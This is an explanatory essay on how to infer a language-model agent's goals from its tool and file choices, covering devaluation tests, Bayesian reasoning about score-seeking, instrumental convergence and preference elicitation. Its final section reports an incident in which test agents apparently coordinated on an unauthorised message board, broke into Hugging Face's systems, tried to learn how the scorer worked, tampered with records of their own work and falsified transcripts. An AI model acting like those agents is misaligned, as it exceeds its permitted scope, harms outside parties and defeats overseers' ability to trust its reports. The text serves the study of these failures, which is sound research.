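Published results from a complete devaluation experiment on a language model are hard to find, but several studies have included parts of one. Schulz and Scheuber cite work in which GPT-3, given a choice task written as text, showed signs of planning from knowledge of what its actions led to. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested planning in eight models, including GPT-4. Planning ability helps an agent respond to changed transitions, but an agent that can plan may not do so when it chooses a tool.

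In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each task had two versions that differed only in what would happen if the model succeeded, such as which nationality's lives it would save. Judges who didn't know about these consequences compared the results. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behavior. This could mean that an outcome's value had little control over how hard the models tried, but they may also have disbelieved the consequences or done their best in both versions. A choice between two tools would be easier to interpret than the quality of an essay.

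A closer relative of contingency degradation comes from Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*. The agents did 90 turns of scheduling work with three groups of tools that all did the same job. Only one group was reliable at any time, and which one it was could change without notice. The names and descriptions stayed the same, so an agent could discover the change only from failed calls. Ye also ran a version of each session without the latest change, for comparison. The table shows the share of turns in which the agent completed the task:

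| Model | No change | First 25 turns after a switch to a group that had never been reliable | Next 25 turns with that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 90% |

After 25 turns of feedback, three of the models still failed at least 32% of turns in the second period. GPT-5.5 did better mainly by calling many tools. In the first period after the switch, it called all three groups in 51% of turns. This is a sensible way to deal with unreliable tools if extra calls carry no penalty, but it is little evidence of whether the agent had identified the reliable group.

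Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked last and to change groups after a failure. Ye measured accuracy by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the reliable group in each period, so shares of 0.8 and 0.5 would give 0.4. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently follow the change when told how, so their earlier scores reflect their default way of choosing tools more than a lack of ability.

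This experiment doesn't settle whether the agents were goal-directed, because the value of the outcome never changed and the agents received feedback throughout. A cue-driven agent can also learn to stop using a tool that keeps failing. To rule out this explanation, Ye's agents would have to learn of the change without using the tools and then choose without seeing the results.

Some trained models would suit a devaluation test. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), training that rewarded only correct answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 turns per task, above an estimate of the most it should need. The model may make the extra calls to be more certain, or out of a habit that formed because calls so often came before a reward. An experimenter could tell the model that only the format of its answer now matters. If it kept calling tools for facts, that would be evidence of habit.

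### A full test for the invoice agent

The following design is hypothetical, and its numbers are only illustrative. It covers both which tool an agent calls and which document it opens.

An experimenter takes an open language model and trains copies of it by reward in a simulated accounts department. Each task concerns one invoice and requires exactly one call. In a tool task, the agent chooses between the ledger query and a warehouse query. In a file task, it has only the file reader and chooses between a price list and a delivery note. Whichever it chooses, it receives a record and turns it into a report:

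| Tool task | File task | Record | Report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger query | Price list | Price record | Price report | 1 |
| Warehouse query | Delivery note | Delivery record | Delivery report | 0.2 |

In the actual prompts, the tools, files, records and reports would have arbitrary code names. Otherwise, after reading that price reports are worthless, an agent could avoid the price list just because both names contain the word "price". Some training tasks offer only one of the two options, so that the agent learns what each one leads to.

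Copy A trains on 20,000 tool tasks and 200 file tasks, and copy B on 200 tool tasks and 20,000 file tasks. This extends Schulz and Scheuber's comparison of brief and long training. If practice creates habits, copy A should call the ledger out of habit but remain flexible about files, and copy B should show the reverse. General damage from training would be less likely to produce this pattern, because both copies complete the same number of tasks.

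The experimenter then makes one of three changes, using new duplicates of A and B for each:

| Change | Total reward after a ledger query | Total reward after a warehouse query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 |
| Price reports become worthless | 0 | 0.2 |
| The accounts system files a price report for every invoice, and a second one earns nothing | 1 | 1.2 |
| Price records now lead to delivery reports, and delivery records to price reports | 0.2 | 1 |

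The tests for goal-directed control use three changes, which are devaluation, contingency degradation and transition revaluation. After any of them, a planner should switch from the ledger to the warehouse and from the price list to the delivery note. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent relies on the same kind of response to changed consequences.

The agent must learn about each change without making the calls. For the devaluation, it submits finished price reports and earns no reward. For the transition change, it starts from a record and produces the new kind of report. For the contingency change, it reads through completed tasks in which the system filed the price report whichever call came first. Some duplicates learn this through further training alone, and others read a one-sentence announcement that doesn't mention the tools or files. In the devaluation, control duplicates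 instead learn that a travel report, which always arrived without their having to make a call, has become worthless. This report corresponds to the free food in Adams and Dickinson's experiment.

During the test, the model's weights stay fixed and the harness returns "Received" for every call. The agent has seen this reply in a few tasks before the change. Each of the 100 tool tasks and 100 file tasks starts in a new context because a model may imitate its own earlier calls, so every context must include the announcement again.

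Several checks help explain why an agent fails to switch. The experimenter tests whether the devaluation worked by offering the agent a choice between finished reports of the two kinds, without requiring a call. The experimenter also asks the agent which report each call produces. A model that can't answer this question may lack the knowledge it needs to plan, and Everitt and colleagues' measure adjusts for ability for a similar reason. Another check varies the code names and the order of the options, which doesn't change the task's difficulty, just as mirroring the grids didn't in Arghal and colleagues' work. Finally, some copies of the agent learn about the devaluation from prompts laid out exactly like the test prompts, while others learn about it from prompts that look different.

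| Hypothesis | Price reports become worthless | Price reports come automatically | Records lead to different reports | What the checks show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plans from outcomes | Switches | Switches | Switches | It knows where each call leads |
| It stores predictions of later states | Switches | Keeps its old choice | Keeps its old choice | It may still name the old reports |
| It has a habit from practice | Keeps only the choice it practised at length | The same | The same | It knows where each call leads |
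| It has weak goal-directed control | Keeps both old choices | Keeps both old choices | Keeps both old choices | It doesn't know where each call leads |
| It plans, but thinks the change applies elsewhere | Keeps its old choice | Keeps its old choice | Keeps its old choice | It switches when the prompts look alike |

Suppose control duplicates call the ledger in 95 of 100 tool tasks and open the price list in 95 of 100 file tasks. After the devaluation, copy A calls the ledger 90 times but opens the price list 12 times, while copy B calls the ledger 15 times and opens the price list 88 times. This would be strong evidence that practice had made each choice habitual. If both copies instead chose the ledger and the price list about ten times each after the devaluation but 90 times each after the transition change, stored predictions would be a better explanation.

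Both copies might also switch tools correctly but keep opening the price list. The agent's goal would then control which tool it calls but not what it looks up. An experiment with only tool tasks would not detect this.

Copy A might appear to have a habit only because it is continuing text about habits. To check this, another copy, the told copy, reads a written history of copy A, including the 20,000 tool tasks, and then the same announcement. If the told copy also keeps the ledger and gives up the price list, copy A's result isn't evidence that practice changed it. If the told copy switches both, practice probably did have an effect on copy A, as long as the told copy can use a written history in another task, such as choosing between two suppliers with different records of late delivery.

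If the trained agent switches correctly after all three changes, the told copy matters less. The trained agent's choices then meet the conditions for goal-directed control, whether it learned to switch from text or from practice.

Most companies that use an agent can't retrain it and don't know how often it practised each choice. They can still announce the three changes, hide the results and run the checks. This would show whether the agent responds to the value and the consequences of its calls. If it didn't, they would have to use the knowledge and layout checks to find out why, since they couldn't compare brief with long training.

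## What an agent's selections reveal about its goal

The full test for the invoice agent works because the experimenter sets the reward for each call. Someone who has only a log of the agent's calls must infer from them which outcome the agent was pursuing.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It needs this kind of reasoning because an agent may pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent could also do what its developers want only because that happens to serve a different goal.

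### Two explanations for opening a file

Suppose the invoice agent is taking a test, and its folder also contains the scorer, the program that will grade its explanation. An observer considers two hypotheses about the agent's goal. Under A, the goal is to do the task, which is to find the true cause of the €260 price. Under B, the goal is to get a high score. From experience with similar agents, the observer gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1.

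Bayes' rule gives the probability of B after the agent takes an action:

P(B | action) = P(B) P(action | B) / [P(A) P(action | A) + P(B) P(action | B)].

The agent first reads the task description. It would do so with probability 0.99, say, under either hypothesis. The probability of B is then 0.099 / (0.891 + 0.099) = 0.1, so the observer has learned nothing. Next, the agent opens the scorer. If an agent that wants to do the task would open it 5% of the time, and one that wants the score 60% of the time, the probability of B rises to

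0.1 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.105 = 0.57.

The answer depends on how many times likelier the action is under B than under A, which here is 12. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Chance of opening the scorer under A | Chance under B | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.10 |

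An agent whose goal is to do the task might open the scorer to find out whether its answer should be a sentence or a code. If the instructions leave the format unclear, a 30% chance that it opens the scorer is as plausible as a 5% chance. An observer could estimate the chance by watching agents whose goals she already knows, but she would face the same problem in learning their goals.

If the agent opens the scorer again, applying the factor of 12 a second time would bring the probability of B to 0.94. This would be a mistake if the unclear instructions explain both visits.

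The calculation also covers only the hypotheses the observer thought of. Suppose she lowers the prior probability of A to 0.8 and gives 0.1 to hypothesis C, that the agent opens every file in its folder out of habit. If C is true, the agent is certain to open the scorer, so after she sees it do so, C has a probability of 0.5, B has 0.3 and A has 0.2.

A choice is much more informative when the goals favor different options. Suppose the scorer gives full marks to any answer that blames an old price list, but an email thread proves that the company agreed to the increase. An agent whose goal is to do the task might still blame the price list 2% of the time, while one whose goal is a high score might do so 90% of the time. In the original example with two hypotheses, that answer would raise the probability of B, the hypothesis that the agent's goal is a high score, from 0.57 to 0.98.

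### Means that serve almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom later developed this idea under the name instrumental convergence, arguing that some means are useful for so many final goals that we should expect a wide range of intelligent agents to pursue them.

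An action that is useful for most goals is poor evidence of which goal an agent has. Suppose the invoice agent asks for access to a locked folder. It might do so with probability 0.30 if it wants to do the task and 0.33 if it wants the score, so the request raises the probability that it wants the score only from 0.1 to 0.109. The same applies to asking for more computing time or searching the web. The observer learns more from what the agent does once it has access, such as whether it opens the supplier's letters or the scorer's settings.

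Convergence can still help with prediction, because a developer could expect an agent to seek resources without knowing its goal. A small example is an agent choosing a tool with more authority than its task requires, since the goal of finishing the task can be enough to lead to that choice.

J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the strength of this prediction in *Instrumental Divergence*. He uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more options open. But he finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

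Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, and that this helps most in predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. But he accepts that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, permission to send email gives the invoice agent more power than permission to read contracts if it needs to persuade the supplier, but less if it needs a price formula.

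Assigning desires at random, as Gallow does, is a useful way to test what rationality alone implies, but training doesn't select an agent's goals at random. If training often rewards an agent for gathering resources, the agent may gather them because of that training, whether or not rationality alone would recommend it. Gathering resources would then be even weaker evidence about the agent's final goal.

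### Rewards that behaviour can't distinguish

Some reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by two, for instance, doesn't change which action is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious case. Take any reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and any function F that assigns a number to each state. The new reward

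R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γF(s′) − F(s)

has the same optimal policies as R, where γ is the discount factor.

For example, suppose γ = 1 and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. F is 0.5 when the agent has the ledger entry and has not finished, and 0 otherwise.

| Course of action | Total under R | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Query the ledger, then answer correctly | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
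| Query the ledger, then give up | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Guess wrongly at once | 0 | 0 |

R′ seems to reward the ledger query for its own sake, because it adds 0.5 for the query, but it subtracts the same amount when the agent finishes. An agent maximising R and one maximising R′ would make the same choices even if the experimenter changed what the ledger returned. This shouldn't worry a developer much, since both functions rank complete courses of action identically, but it means we can't read each number in an inferred reward function as a separate thing the agent wants.

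Rewards that agree only in the situations an observer has seen are more dangerous than rewards that agree in every situation. They can diverge in a new situation, such as one where the scorer accepts a wrong answer. According to Arghal and colleagues, behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent saw its whole situation, acted optimally and carried its goal over perfectly to new environments, and if the observer could design those environments. They consider these strong assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

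### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs, so an observer who knows its goal may still be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much past behaviour reveals about choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

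In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its utility is 1 for a good outcome and 0 otherwise. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Good outcome with treatment 0 | Good outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
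| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. Patients of kinds 1 and 4 were already at that level. Treatment 1 helps both kinds and treatment 0 helps only kind 4, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 in the overall success rate. The other three kinds make up 60% of patients, and how they would respond at level 1 can't be determined from the training data. Treatment 1's total lead could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

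Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the training data equally well but predict different success rates with the drug:

| Internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One that favours treatment 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One that favours treatment 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Nothing in the AI's earlier behaviour shows which model it has, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

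The uncertainty shrinks if the new condition was common in training. If 90% of patients had already been at level 1, with the same lead of 0.2, the other 10% could move the lead only to between 0.1 and 0.3. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Evidence from several environments can also narrow the range. But if the AI learns that something has changed and the observer has no idea how it changed, the observer can't rule out any choice.

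The calculation so far assumes that the observer can measure what the AI values. If the AI has its own standard of a good outcome, and the observer knows nothing about how that standard relates to the real one, past behaviour gives no information about which treatment the AI will prefer. If the observer knows that at least 90% of really good outcomes also count as good by the AI's standard, the AI's preference for treatment 1 must lie between −0.64 and 0.82, which is a wider range than before but still excludes some possibilities.

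These results also make it harder to infer an agent's goal from its choices. If the AI switches to treatment 0, it may have a different goal from the one the observer assumed, or it may have the same goal but an unexpected belief about the drug.

### Asking models what they value

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models directly which outcomes they preferred. They tested 23 models on pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, and a model could reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders. They then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, using the formula

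P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should prefer the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time.

To test whether models value some states as means to an end, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. Suppose an agent with the ledger entry has a 70% chance of finding the cause, and one without it has a 20% chance. If a model assigns a utility of 1 to finding the cause and 0 to failing, it should assign 0.7 to having the entry and 0.2 to lacking it. A utility of 0.95 for having the entry would be inconsistent with valuing it only as a means to finding the cause.

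The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the fit was poor, so the good fit isn't just a product of a flexible formula. The result is good evidence that the more capable models' stated preferences reflect how one outcome leads to another, but much weaker evidence that the models have goals that control what they do.

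Part of the reason is that the models were answering questions, not choosing actions with consequences. In the essay-writing experiments of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models' preferences didn't reliably lead to better work. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But this compares the models' answers with other answers, not with actions. A model could also have learned from human writing which things people value as means, and repeat those judgements without using them to choose.

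A model forced to choose between two options can't say that it has no preference. Asking in both orders helps, but a model that always answers "A" then appears indifferent between all outcomes, when it may just be in the habit of picking the first option. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that language models' answers to questions about cultural values were highly unstable across different formats. Answers in the test of means and ends may be unstable too, which is a reason to repeat it with other wordings and an option for "no preference".

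Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. The models' utilities correlated moderately with non-coercive power. More capable models tended to disfavour coercive power, with some exceptions. A correlation can't show whether a model values power for its own sake or for what power makes possible. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that the extra power would not affect any other outcome, then asking for its preferences again.

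### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working separately on tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

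The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites an early account from OpenAI that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. The article also describes METR's call for companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives. After its own investigation, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked.

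The break-in alone doesn't show which motive the agents had, because records of other attempts at the benchmark could contain both solutions and clues about scoring. Their earlier discoveries are better evidence. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce the correct final answer to any of their tasks, so they would have had little reason to keep looking if they had wanted only the answers. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in an unintended way. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve as intended, and METR's report estimates that this was true for 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs.

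The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version didn't, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. An observer who knew this, but not what the agents believed, might have concluded that they didn't care about the score.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were related to the hardest 22%. This could mean that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks or that they only wanted to pass, since agents with either goal would need the most help with those tasks.

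There is strong evidence that many of the agents weren't simply trying to do the task as instructed. Their instructions allowed only the intended approach, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work. An agent that wanted to solve the task in the permitted way would have little reason to tamper with those records.

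It is less clear whether each agent wanted a high score for itself. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments that helped the group. Several of these agents believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. Others may have wanted to help the group, or treated other agents' requests as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The goal "obtain the score" is therefore too broad to explain every agent's choices.

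METR's investigators had much better evidence than a list of actions, because they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning, so they had little reason to disguise their motives there. Their reasoning was consistent with their messages and with what they already knew, which makes METR's account more convincing than the theory that the agents were stealing answers.

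The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were too long to read in full. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. In its analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and METR couldn't rule out that it had been deliberately misleading. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

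OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. Some commenters on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* questioned the report's independence because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

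The investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. With access to it, they could have given new copies similar tasks in a sealed simulation and told some of them that the scorer checked only the final answer. If the agents had wanted information about the scorer only to pass, those copies should submit their answers and stop investigating the scorer. If the copies believed what they had been told but kept investigating, METR's explanation would be incomplete.
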